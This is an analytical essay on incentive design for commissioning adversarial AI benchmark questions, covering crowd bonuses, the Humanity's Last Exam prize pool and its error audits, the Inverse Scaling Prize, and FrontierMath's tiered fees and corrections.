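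The middle column is useful for setting fees because the questions that fooled the model were generally worse training material than a random sample from the same writers. A buyer who keeps only the questions that fooled the model may therefore be throwing away good work. Those questions may also have had more errors in their reference answers, since the checkers saw only a fifth of the questions. But all these scores measure how useful the questions are for training, and a question that is of little use for training can still be a good test of a model.

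The trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the bonus, because the adversarial writers, unlike the ordinary writers, also saw the model's answers and were told to fool it. To isolate the effect of the bonus, researchers would need another group that tried to fool the model for the basic fee alone. That group might do almost as well, since many red teamers do similar work out of curiosity and for fun.

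Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Models in the Loop* and got a different result. They paid the bonus only after other workers had confirmed that the question was valid and the model was wrong, and three people checked every question. Their target was a stronger version of ELECTRA. Of the adversarial writers' questions, 1.86 percent were valid and fooled the model, compared with 0.63 percent of the ordinary writers'. By their measure, a valid success took about 81 minutes of writing time in the adversarial group and more than three hours in the ordinary group. At $15 an hour, that is about $20 and $48 respectively.

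In this study, models trained on the adversarial questions did better on outside datasets, averaging 58.8 against 52.0. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial questions help most when the collection is small, and theirs had only 2,000 questions per group. The fuller checking may also have helped. Neither study varied the amount of checking, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but the low success rate against the stronger one shows that the bonus has to grow as models improve. With a bonus of 15 cents per success, a writer who fooled BERT 27 percent of the time could expect about 4 cents in bonus per question, on top of 15 cents in base pay. At a success rate of 1.86 percent, the expected bonus falls to less than a third of a cent per question, and the buyer would have to offer about $2.20 per success to restore the original incentive.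 Checking also becomes more important, because writers' mistakes account for a larger share of the model's apparent failures.

### Rules for stopping and scoring

A buyer can also reward success by letting the writer stop. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) showed workers photographs and asked them to write questions about them that a model would answer incorrectly. A worker finished with a photograph after the first success or after ten attempts, and could skip it after three failures. On average, a success took about five attempts and four minutes.

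Suppose writers earn $0.50 per photograph whether or not they fool the model. At about 43 seconds per attempt, a writer who always succeeds on the first attempt earns $42 an hour, while one who fails ten times on each photograph earns about $4. The stopping rule therefore strongly rewards success even without a bonus, and it limits the time a writer can lose on one photograph. Letting writers skip photographs probably reduces coverage, because they will tend to skip the ones on which the model does well.

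The workers decided whether the model's answer was wrong, so they could finish early by claiming a success. Checkers later rejected 4,552 of the 33,074 claims (14 percent). The figures do not separate dishonest claims from honest mistakes and unclear questions, but they show that a buyer should not let the writer's own verdict trigger payment.

Automatic scoring has problems of its own. Kaushik and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if its word overlap with the writer's answer was below 40 percent, using the formula

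F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer, and R is the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's answer. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing questions under the same rule in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. In one case the writer's answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model gave only the title of the first film. All four of the model's words appear in the writer's seven-word answer, so P is 1, R is 4/7 and the overlap is 73 percent. The system counted the model's answer as correct, although it named the wrong film. Scoring faults like this were the main reason 10 of the team's 100 questions received no credit for fooling the model.

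The rule can also pay a bonus when the model hasn't really failed. If the writer marks a 20-word answer and the model gives only the four words that matter, the overlap is 33 percent and the writer still earns the bonus. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they began asking for things like the "full location" of a story. They concluded that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real uses, and proposed that annotation platforms also score how natural a question is.

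All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, and 45 of their 100 questions fooled the model. Each success took about 26 minutes of total working time for one person, 46 for a pair and 74 for a group of three. At $100 an hour, a solo success would cost about $43, excluding any independent check. The team was small and did not assign people to groups at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost of expert writers.

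### How the target model shapes the collection

Writers soon learn which questions a model answers well, and they stop writing them. In the BERT part of their trial, Kaushik and colleagues counted the opening words of the questions in three samples:

| Opening word | Ordinary writers | Random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |
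| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |

The fall from 148 to 103 "when" questions reflects what the writers chose to ask, since the second sample includes questions that failed to fool BERT. The further fall to 50 comes from keeping only the questions that succeeded. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, which gave writers a reason to avoid asking for them. In samples of 100 questions, 7 from the ordinary writers needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 from writers trying to fool BERT. Writers who faced ELECTRA also asked less about dates, but they wrote hardly any more numerical questions than the ordinary writers.

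A buyer who wants a broad test can counter this by setting quotas or separate prices for each type of question. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers ordinary questions and asking them to make changes until the model fails. The original questions then determine the range of subjects, and the writer only adds difficulty.

A test built around one model may also be poor at comparing others. In the study by Sheng and colleagues, the model that the writers tried to fool scored 10 percent on the finished dataset. A model with the same design but a different random start scored 27 percent. Some gap was inevitable, because each question was included only if the first model got it wrong. Most other models scored between 25 and 29 percent, so the writers had largely found weaknesses that the models shared.

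But the scores hardly distinguished one model from another. UNITER-Large had beaten a model called MMBT by 74 to 58 percent on the ordinary test, but both scored 27 percent on the adversarial one, as did a language model that never saw the photographs. People scored 91 percent. The dataset therefore measured a real gap between people and models, but a buyer could not have used it to choose between UNITER-Large and MMBT.

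Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence on rankings in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an algorithm to remove questions that were easy for a particular model, and repeated this with 18 different models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. The models' ranking varied with the model used for filtering, and a model did especially badly when the filter was based on the same pretrained model.

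The filter also selected a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues saw similar patterns in two datasets that people had written to fool a model, but two are too few for firm conclusions. Some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance, because small differences in score can change a model's rank when every model scores close to what guessing would achieve.

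Using several models as targets reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives an example with a panel of four models, where a question stays in the benchmark if fewer than half of them answer it correctly. Suppose exactly one of the models other than model A answers a question correctly. If A fails, only one of the four is right and the question stays. If A succeeds, two are right and the question is removed. A's answer can therefore remove only questions that A got right and keep only questions that A got wrong.

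As a result, a panel member scores no higher on questions chosen with its own vote than on those chosen with an outside model's vote in its place, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty persisted when the models received the tasks in another format. Giving half the panel's seats to one line of models also put that line's other models at a small disadvantage. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, Li did not establish that any panel model switched rank with an unrelated system, so the effect on a ranking may often be small.

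A buyer can tie bonuses to models from several developers and leave those models out of the published ranking. Scoring questions against models the writers have not seen also helps, and Sung and colleagues did this for their prizes.

### When a bonus improves quality

General experiments on crowd pay help separate the effect of money from the effect of seeing a model's answers. Mason and Watts (2009) paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. According to The Penn Gazette, which reported a talk by Watts, people did more work when the pay was higher, but the work was no more accurate. People who were already doing badly produced more poor work. Mason and Watts found that better-paid workers thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated than the others. They got better results for less money when they paid for completing a quota than when they paid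 by the piece.

Ho and colleagues, whose proofreading experiment also tested the threat of rejection, found that higher pay could improve quality. A $1 bonus for finding at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found led people to find 1.3 more of the 20 planted mistakes. Paying everyone an extra $1 had the same effect, but cost a total of $1.50 per worker, compared with $0.97 for the bonus scheme. Ho and colleagues attribute the conflict with Mason and Watts to what workers believed about the buyer's standard. Their workers didn't know how much they had to do for their work to be accepted, so higher pay gave them more reason to be careful. In the earlier experiments, the tasks were easy or the instructions may have made the standard clear.

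The size of the bonus and the difficulty of the target also mattered. A bonus of $0.05 on a basic fee of $0.50 had little or no effect, and larger bonuses brought diminishing returns. Targets of 25 and 75 percent gave similar improvements, but a target of 100 percent did not significantly improve the work, perhaps because some people gave up. In another task, transcribing speech with heavy accents, the $1 bonus made no significant difference, even though average accuracy was only about 75 percent. People who spent longer on that task did no better.

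Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at a flat fee to test whether more effort improves the work, by comparing the time people spend with the quality of what they produce. For test questions, a buyer should make this comparison separately for validity and for difficulty. If extra time produces more model failures but no fewer errors in the writers' own answers, a bonus for failures will not make those answers more accurate.

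By these standards, Kaushik and colleagues offered a large bonus, equal to the basic fee for a question. Its main weakness was probably that it rewarded fooling the model. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* points out that studies in which pay improves quality depend on objective criteria for judging the work. A program can easily record whether a model failed, but someone has to judge whether the question was fair.

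### Writers who use AI to draft items

Bartolo and colleagues also tested an assistant that suggested questions, which writers could accept, edit or ignore. One group received no bonus and did not see the target model's answers, but the assistant offered them questions that the target had answered poorly. Their rate of valid successes was 4.02 percent, compared with 1.86 percent for unassisted writers who were offered the bonus and saw the target's answers. A buyer may therefore get more questions that fool the model by giving writers better starting material than by paying them a bonus.

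Combining the assistant with the bonus and suggested answers raised the success rate to about 9.5 percent and cut the time per valid success from 81 minutes to 11. Bartolo and colleagues tried 15 combinations of assistant and bonus. Models trained on the resulting questions all scored lower on outside datasets (54.5 to 58.4) than those trained on the unassisted adversarial questions (58.8), but 11 of the 15 scored higher on the hardest adversarial test.

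Writers now have much stronger assistants, whether or not the buyer provides them. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) cites research in which 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers used language models to summarise text, and nearly half continued to do so secretly when asked not to. Bonuses may add to the temptation. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer questions with AI help, tried paying participants $0.10 for each correct answer and recognised that this might lead them to look up the answers with Google or ChatGPT.

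AI drafts can be good enough to pass a quick check. *YourBench* (2025) used language models to generate test questions from documents. After automatic filtering, human reviewers judged about 85 percent of the questions valid. The models that wrote the most reliable questions tended to write routine ones, and some that wrote more varied questions made slightly more errors.

A bonus for fooling a model would make the remaining errors profitable. Suppose a writer generates 100 draft questions, of which 85 are valid, and submits only those that the target model fails. If the model answers 95 percent of the valid questions correctly and is marked wrong on all 15 faulty ones, only about 4 of the 19 submissions will be valid. The writer could collect 19 bonuses for a few minutes' work, and the buyer would have to pay someone to identify the valid questions.

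A buyer can instead generate the drafts openly and pay experts to criticise them. For *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals on AI-written answers to 520 business queries. The researchers designed each critique to take less than five minutes, so the answers to one query needed at most about 37 minutes of expert time. A language model then revised the answers. In a blind comparison, 100 other professionals rated the revised answers significantly higher than the originals the first group had liked best, and the weakest originals improved most.

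Revisions based on written comments made better use of financial knowledge, while revisions based only on the experts' votes were better at removing irrelevant material. Comments are therefore worth paying for where an answer depends on specialist knowledge. Ling and colleagues did not compare the revised answers with ones experts had written from scratch, so they could not measure what a buyer loses by not having experts write the answers.

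Where experts do write the items, a buyer can pay for accepted items instead of model failures. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) first paid expert question writers $50 an hour and later switched to a fee per accepted question, which still worked out at $50 an hour or more. With a per-question fee, a writer earns nothing for an AI draft that fails review, although the reviewer still has to read it.

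## Prize pools for hard questions and new tests

A prize pool fixes the buyer's total cost in advance, however many people enter. In autumn 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, used a $500,000 pool to collect questions for Humanity's Last Exam. They meant this to be the last broad academic exam of its kind for AI. Several teams have since audited the answers, so the exam is unusually good evidence of what a large prize pool can buy.

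### Half a million dollars for 550 questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so half of the money went to the top 50. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and contributors with more accepted questions were listed earlier.

Writers had to supply a question with either a short answer or at least five options, and a worked solution. The submission system tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question,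 for instance by altering the number of options.

| Stage | Approximate number of questions | Prize pool divided by that number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts at fooling the models | 70,000 | $7 |
| Sent to expert review | 13,000 | $38 |
| Candidates after the first reviews | 6,000 | $83 |
| Final public exam | 2,500 | $200 |

At $38 per question sent to review, a writer who values their time at $50 an hour would break even at about 46 minutes per question, including time spent on earlier drafts that the models answered correctly. That is not long for a question meant to require graduate-level knowledge. The $38 is also an average, and 96 percent of the questions sent to review could win no money.

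Suppose this writer has finished a question and is deciding whether to spend two more hours checking the answer. The time is worth $100, so the check would have to raise the chance of a $500 prize by 20 percentage points to pay for itself, which is unlikely if the reviewers don't work through the solution. In the same two hours, the writer could produce three more questions at 40 minutes each, which would earn about $115 on average if they were typical of those sent to review.

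A leading specialist with a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 prize, by contrast, would earn $500 per question on average, enough to justify ten hours of work. The large prizes may therefore have drawn careful work from people who thought they could win, while giving everyone else a reason to send in several quick attempts. The organisers' checks suggest that some people did send in quick attempts. When the organisers looked for groups of questions that were likely to be imprecise, they used a writer's low acceptance rate as one of the warning signs.

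Co-authorship may have mattered as much as the money. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the final exam, far more than could have won a large prize. After the first release, the organisers reopened the platform to latecomers and received thousands more submissions, which they judged similar in difficulty and quality. The 550 advertised prizes were for the original contest, so the latecomers were probably working mainly for credit or out of interest. If so, a smaller prize pool might have attracted many of the same questions.

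The prizes were the same for every subject, and the exam's questions are spread unevenly. Mathematics accounts for 41 percent of them, the humanities and social sciences for 9 percent, and engineering for 4 percent. The effective number of subjects, calculated as for AdvQA, is about 4.5 out of 8. The prizes are not the only cause, because the organisers wanted to emphasise mathematics. A buyer who wanted an even spread could have reserved $62,500 for each of the eight subject groups.

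### What the reviewers checked

Every reviewer had a graduate degree in the field they reviewed. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews of about three to five minutes each, mainly to help the writer improve it. The organisers and selected reviewers then chose the questions for the exam. Phan and colleagues' instructions did not require reviewers to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

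This rule made it possible to handle 13,000 submissions. Even at a few minutes each, the first round must have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours. But the rule exempts the questions that most need checking. A graduate-level problem that an expert can verify in five minutes is probably one of the easier ones, and a writer's mistake is most likely to go unnoticed in a long derivation or an obscure fact.

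The model filter makes light review riskier because it lets through nearly every question with a wrong reference answer. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had wrong reference answers, they would make up about 16 percent of the 13,000 questions sent to review. The real numbers would differ, since many attempts were revisions of the same question and the reviewers caught some mistakes.

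A full check would have been expensive but not out of proportion to the prizes. At $100 an hour, having an expert spend one hour on each of the 2,500 public questions would have cost $250,000. Checking only the 550 prize-winning questions, with two experts spending an hour each on every question, would have cost $110,000.

### How many of the answers are wrong

The organisers made their own estimate before release. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors describe the method in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. The organisers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student found an error, the organisers, the question's writer and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised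 other questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise with a new sample of 200.

From this work they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4 percent, which would mean about 385 disputed questions in the public exam. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. The writers joined the discussion, which could have lowered the estimate if some of them talked auditors out of valid objections. Their involvement could also have made the estimate more accurate, because a writer sometimes knows the subject better than the student auditor.

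In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a much higher figure for chemistry and biology. It checked the text-only questions in those subjects using an AI literature search and human review, and found that about 29 percent had answers that conflicted with published evidence (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer, combined with a review that didn't require a full check.

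One of its examples is the question of which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second. Chemists expect it would be a solid at room temperature and not behave much like a noble gas. The question is a good trap for a model that answers "radon", but a chemist could reasonably give the same answer.

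The organisers responded with a review of a biology, chemistry and health subset that FutureHouse had proposed. With several reviewers per question and a chance for the writer to reply, the disagreement rate was about 18 percent. Counting a question as faulty whenever a single reviewer objected raised the rate to 25 percent. So the rule for settling disputes accounts for 7 of the 11 points between 18 and 29 percent.

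| Audit | Questions covered | How the auditors decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' general audit | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Students solved them, then discussed errors with the writer | 15.4% disputed |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | AI literature search and human review | About 29% in conflict with the literature |
| Organisers' subject audit | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Several reviewers and a reply from the writer | About 18% disputed |
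| The same subject audit | The same subset | One objection was enough | 25% disputed |

The most extensive audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question's wording, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers accepted a question unchanged only if both the wording and the answer seemed sound. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and internal experts chose between them or combined them.

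Zhai and colleagues left only 668 questions, or 27 percent, unchanged. They revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. The share of faulty questions may be lower than 73 percent, because some revisions affected only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring. Many of the uncertain questions come from subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the team often could not establish whether an answer was right. The team also required positive evidence that a question was valid, so a sound question on an obscure subject could easily end up in the uncertain group.

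The published scores allow a better estimate. After the revision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.9 points higher on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 7.8 points higher on the text-only exam as a whole. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 7.8/29.9, or 26 percent, of that exam. The same calculation gives 26 percent for four of the other six models, and 24 and 29 percent for the other two. Some of the changes only corrected notation, especially in computer science, but most of the defective answers were incorrect.

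The scores also show how easy the repaired questions were. The last column of this table is an estimate for all the other text-only questions, calculated from the published scores by assuming that 26 percent of questions changed.

| Model | Repaired questions, original version | Repaired questions, new version | All other questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
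| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

For Grok 4.1, the weakest model in the table, the repaired questions were much easier than the rest. This would make sense if the filter had let in easy questions because their reference answers were wrong. Another possible explanation is that some of the new answers moved towards what models tend to say, because Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest repairs and showed those models earlier model responses. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

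The corrections barely changed the ranking. All seven models gained about 8 to 12 points, and none overtook another, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had been tied, moved slightly apart. A buyer who only wants to know which model is better may therefore be able to tolerate a fair number of errors. Errors matter more to someone who wants to know how far models are from expert level. If 15.4 percent of the answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score only about 85 percent.

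### The organisers' reply

The organisers argue that questions this specialised need more than one reviewer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, which settled the matter in the writer's favour. The drop from 25 to 18 percent supports their argument. They also say that their overall rate is in line with those of other well-known benchmarks, and that experts often disagree about complex medical questions.

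They also point out that some questions draw on the writers' own experiments, so an outside reviewer may find nothing about them in the literature. One repair in *HLE-Verified* illustrates the difficulty. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asked what fraction of the proposals the target would accept if the same model served as both draft and target. The original answer was less than 1, because the hardware performs the two sets of calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had run the test might well defend the original.

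A buyer can't easily tell a correct answer that nobody else can confirm from a mistake. A writer who relies on unpublished results could submit data or a description of the experiment, and the buyer could pay more for the extra work. Otherwise the exam may mark a model wrong for giving the best answer that the published evidence supports.

Third, the organisers argue that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers had looked for evidence that the answer was correct regardless of the other options. This could explain some of the disagreements, but only 24 percent of the exam is multiple choice. Accepting the most plausible option is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' rule that every question should have an unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept. If an answer only has to be the best of five options, the wording of the question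 should make that clear.

None of the audits shows whether FutureHouse was right to blame the incentive, because the organisers did not collect a second set of questions without the model filter, or with the same filter and a different form of payment. The errors could come from writers who hurried to win prizes, from a filter that concentrated ordinary mistakes, or from reviewers who had only a few minutes. All three probably contributed, but the audits can't show how much each one did.

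The organisers could still audit the attempted questions that models answered correctly, to see how often writers made mistakes before the filter selected among their questions. If the error rate there were only 2 or 3 percent, the filter would be the most likely explanation for the errors in the accepted questions. The organisers could also compare the 550 prize-winning questions with the other accepted ones. Fewer errors among the winners would suggest that the judges could recognise careful work, though it would not show whether the money had caused it.

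### Correcting the exam after release

In February 2025, a month after the first results, the organisers began offering rewards for reporting mistakes. This error bounty covered only major faults in questions or answers, and only the first person to report each one could be paid. Scale AI published no amounts, and the terms let the organisers make every decision about rewards, with no guarantee of payment even for a serious error. Anyone who posted an error publicly was disqualified. The programme closed on 21 March.

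The organisers checked each report, with help from the question's writer where necessary. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The public exam shrank from 2,700 to 2,500 questions, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers must have removed more than 200, because they replaced some from a backup pool.

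FutureHouse published its findings four months after the bounty closed, and Zhai and colleagues began with the finished set of 2,500, so the bounty missed many errors. The lack of a stated reward may have been one reason. A chemist who needs three hours to prove that an answer is wrong has little reason to start without knowing whether the report will earn $20 or $500, or whether someone else has already reported the error. Another reason may have been that the programme was open for less than two months. It is impossible to tell which mattered most without figures for the number of reports and the sums paid.

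The organisers have since maintained a separate version, HLE-Rolling, which they correct and extend. Its September 2026 update followed a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Such replacements keep the exam useful as models improve, but if "easy" means that models get the question right, the faulty questions stay in the exam. Removing 500 easy questions from an exam with 385 faulty ones would raise the faulty share from 15 to 19 percent before any replacements were added. The remaining questions therefore need to be checked again in each round of replacement.

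The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8 percent, and the models ranked second to sixth scored between 44.3 and 46.5 percent. The differences among those five models are much smaller than the share of questions in dispute.

### A prize for whole tests

A buyer can also offer prizes for complete tests, so that the judges assess a few dozen entries in depth instead of thousands of single questions. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 to 2023, for example, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, although larger models usually do better. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran the contest, describe the results in *Inverse Scaling*.

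The pool was $250,000, with a grand prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000. Each entrant submitted a dataset and an explanation of why the task mattered. Entrants could try their tasks on publicly available models, but the organisers also tested the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use. The AdvQA prizes had a similar safeguard.

Reviewers judged entries on six criteria: how strongly performance fell as models grew, whether it fell across different model families, how important the task was, how surprising the result was, how well the examples covered the supposed weakness, and whether others could reproduce the finding. An entry therefore could not win just by showing many model failures. The contest had two rounds, so people could improve an entry after the first.

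The organisers received more than 80 entries. They awarded 11 third prizes, totalling $55,000 or 22 percent of the pool, but no grand or second prizes, because no entry met the standard for those. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, offered a fixed number of awards for the highest-ranked questions, whatever their absolute quality.

A minimum standard shifts more risk to the entrants. With 80 entries, the full pool would have been worth about $3,100 per entry, but the prizes paid averaged less than $700. Building a dataset of several hundred examples can take weeks, so few people would do it for that money alone. If a buyer often withholds the largest prizes, experienced entrants will learn to discount the advertised figure. Publishing examples of work that would and would not qualify can reduce that problem.

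One of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, shows what the judges were looking for. The model had to decide whether somebody had been right to take a bet. Suppose Anna has a 90 percent chance of winning $5 and a 10 percent chance of losing $500. On average she would lose $45.50, so taking the bet is a mistake even if she wins. The prompt began with several solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. Larger models were more likely to pick up this misleading pattern and judge the decision by its result.

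In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) later tested the 11 winning tasks on larger models, up to the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. Performance still declined steadily on only four tasks, while on six it fell as models grew and then rose again. They suggest that small models mostly guess, medium-sized ones learn an easier but wrong task, and the largest can ignore the distraction and do the right one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got every Hindsight Neglect question right.

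The prize money was not wasted, despite the reversal. The tasks had correct answers, exposed real weaknesses in the models of the time, and showed that a trend across small models could not be relied on to continue. But a buyer who wants a test that stays difficult for years should not judge entries mainly by how current models perform, because the criteria for importance and coverage are more likely to remain useful after the models change.

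The Center for AI Safety used a similar format for SafeBench, a competition for new AI safety benchmarks. It offered $250,000 and in 2025 awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The winners included AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can hijack an AI assistant, and Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Judges of such entries can read a full paper, inspect the data and see whether other researchers have begun to use the test, which would be impractical to do for 13,000 separate questions.

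AgentDojo and Cybench came out in 2024, before the competition closed, and academic credit would have been a reason to build them even without a prize. A prize for a finished benchmark may therefore reward good work without causing much more of it. A buyer who needs a test that nobody is building could instead pay part of the money at the start, based on a proposal and a small sample, and the rest when the test is finished.

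## Fees that rise with difficulty

Few specialists will spend several days on a problem for a small chance of a prize. A buyer can instead commission problems from named experts and agree beforehand to pay more for harder ones. Writers then know roughly what a problem will earn, and the buyer knows whom to ask when an answer looks wrong. But someone has to judge each problem's difficulty, and writers earn more if their problems look harder than they are.

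FrontierMath is a well-documented example. Epoch AI, a research institute, built this benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Each answer is a definite mathematical object, often a large whole number, so a program can check it.

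### The terms for writers

Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* advertised for up to three authors. It offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus a fee for each question, from $300 for the easiest that met its criteria to $1,000 for the hardest. Epoch AI promised to share the difficulty criteria before anyone signed. It expected a full-time author to earn about $10,000 a month and contribute 30 to 100 questions in all. The advertisement doesn't name FrontierMath, though its description of the benchmark fits. Other contributors may have had different contracts.

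An author who earns $10,000 a month gets $8,000 of it from question fees, or $50 an hour over 160 working hours. At that rate, a $300 question pays for 6 hours of work and a $1,000 question pays for 20. If an author needs 30 hours to write a $1,000 question, the hardest kind, they earn only about $33 an hour and would do better to write easy ones. A buyer should therefore run a pilot to find out how long each tier takes to write, and set the fees in proportion.

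Authors also had to check one another's questions, and the advertisement mentions no separate fee for this. An author who spent an hour looking for a mistake in a colleague's solution would have given up about $50 in question fees. This is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Mercor, a company that hires experts for AI work, offers in its advertisement *IMO Experts* to pay for each accepted review as well as each accepted problem.

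Epoch AI also wanted a salaried mathematician to lead the work, at $200,000 a year for seven months, or about $117,000. Someone on a salary can reject a faulty question without losing money. But Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* gives a target of about 1,000 problems, or roughly seven per working day. Nobody could solve that many hard problems from scratch, so the lead would have had to rely on the authors' reviews.

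Epoch AI made different arrangements for Tier 4. Its *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* announced a two-day meeting in Berkeley that May to finish the set. Epoch AI offered participants a travel stipend and expected each to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research. Colleagues in nearby fields would then help make the problems harder for AI. Judges would give an award for the best problem, based on its originality, its depth and how long they expected it to stay unsolved by AI. The invitation sets out no fee per problem, though Epoch AI may have paid for problems separately.

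### How to set a tier, and how writers can game it

A buyer can base the fee tier on the writer's own claim of difficulty, a reviewer's estimate, the time solvers need, or a model's failures. Each method gives the writer a different way to get a higher fee for the same problem.

| Basis for the tier | How a writer can game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Author's claim | Describe an ordinary problem as hard | Use the claim only to choose a suitable reviewer |
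| Reviewer's estimate | Add long calculations or strange notation, or leave a shortcut out of the worked solution | Have the reviewer try the problem before reading the solution |
| Solvers' time | Leave out a definition, so that solvers spend hours guessing what the question means | Count only solvers who reach the reference answer and find the wording clear |
| Model failure | Submit a wrong answer, or exploit a quirk of one model | Confirm the answer first, then test models the writer has not seen |

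Wide gaps between tiers make gaming more tempting. Suppose an author can make a $300 problem pass for a $1,000 problem by spending two more hours adding steps. The author earns $350 for each of those hours, seven times the usual rate of $50. The extra steps also make mistakes more likely. If each step has a 2 percent chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that a solution contains at least one is 10 percent with 5 steps and 33 percent with 20.

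The time people take to solve a problem is a direct measure of how hard it is for them, but collecting it is expensive. Paying three mathematicians $100 an hour to spend eight hours each on a problem costs $2,400, more than twice Epoch AI's highest advertised fee. A shorter session, such as the 4.5 hours in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, can't distinguish a problem that takes two days from one that takes two weeks.

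Model failure is much cheaper to measure, but whether a model fails depends on the test conditions. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. The model solved 85 of them in a single run and 134 at least once in 32 runs. With more attempts, it could therefore solve about a quarter of the problems it failed in a single run. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, probably because it was the only one with a web search tool.

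A model that can search may also find a shortcut that the problem's author did not intend. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that extra thinking time, tools and repeated attempts may explain why OpenAI got better results from o3-mini than an outside user did. A contract that ties the fee to model failure should therefore specify the model, its tools, its time limit and the number of attempts.

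### The correction of June 2026

Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. The counts of corrected and removed problems in this table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed | Share removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 2% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 14% |
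| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 3% |

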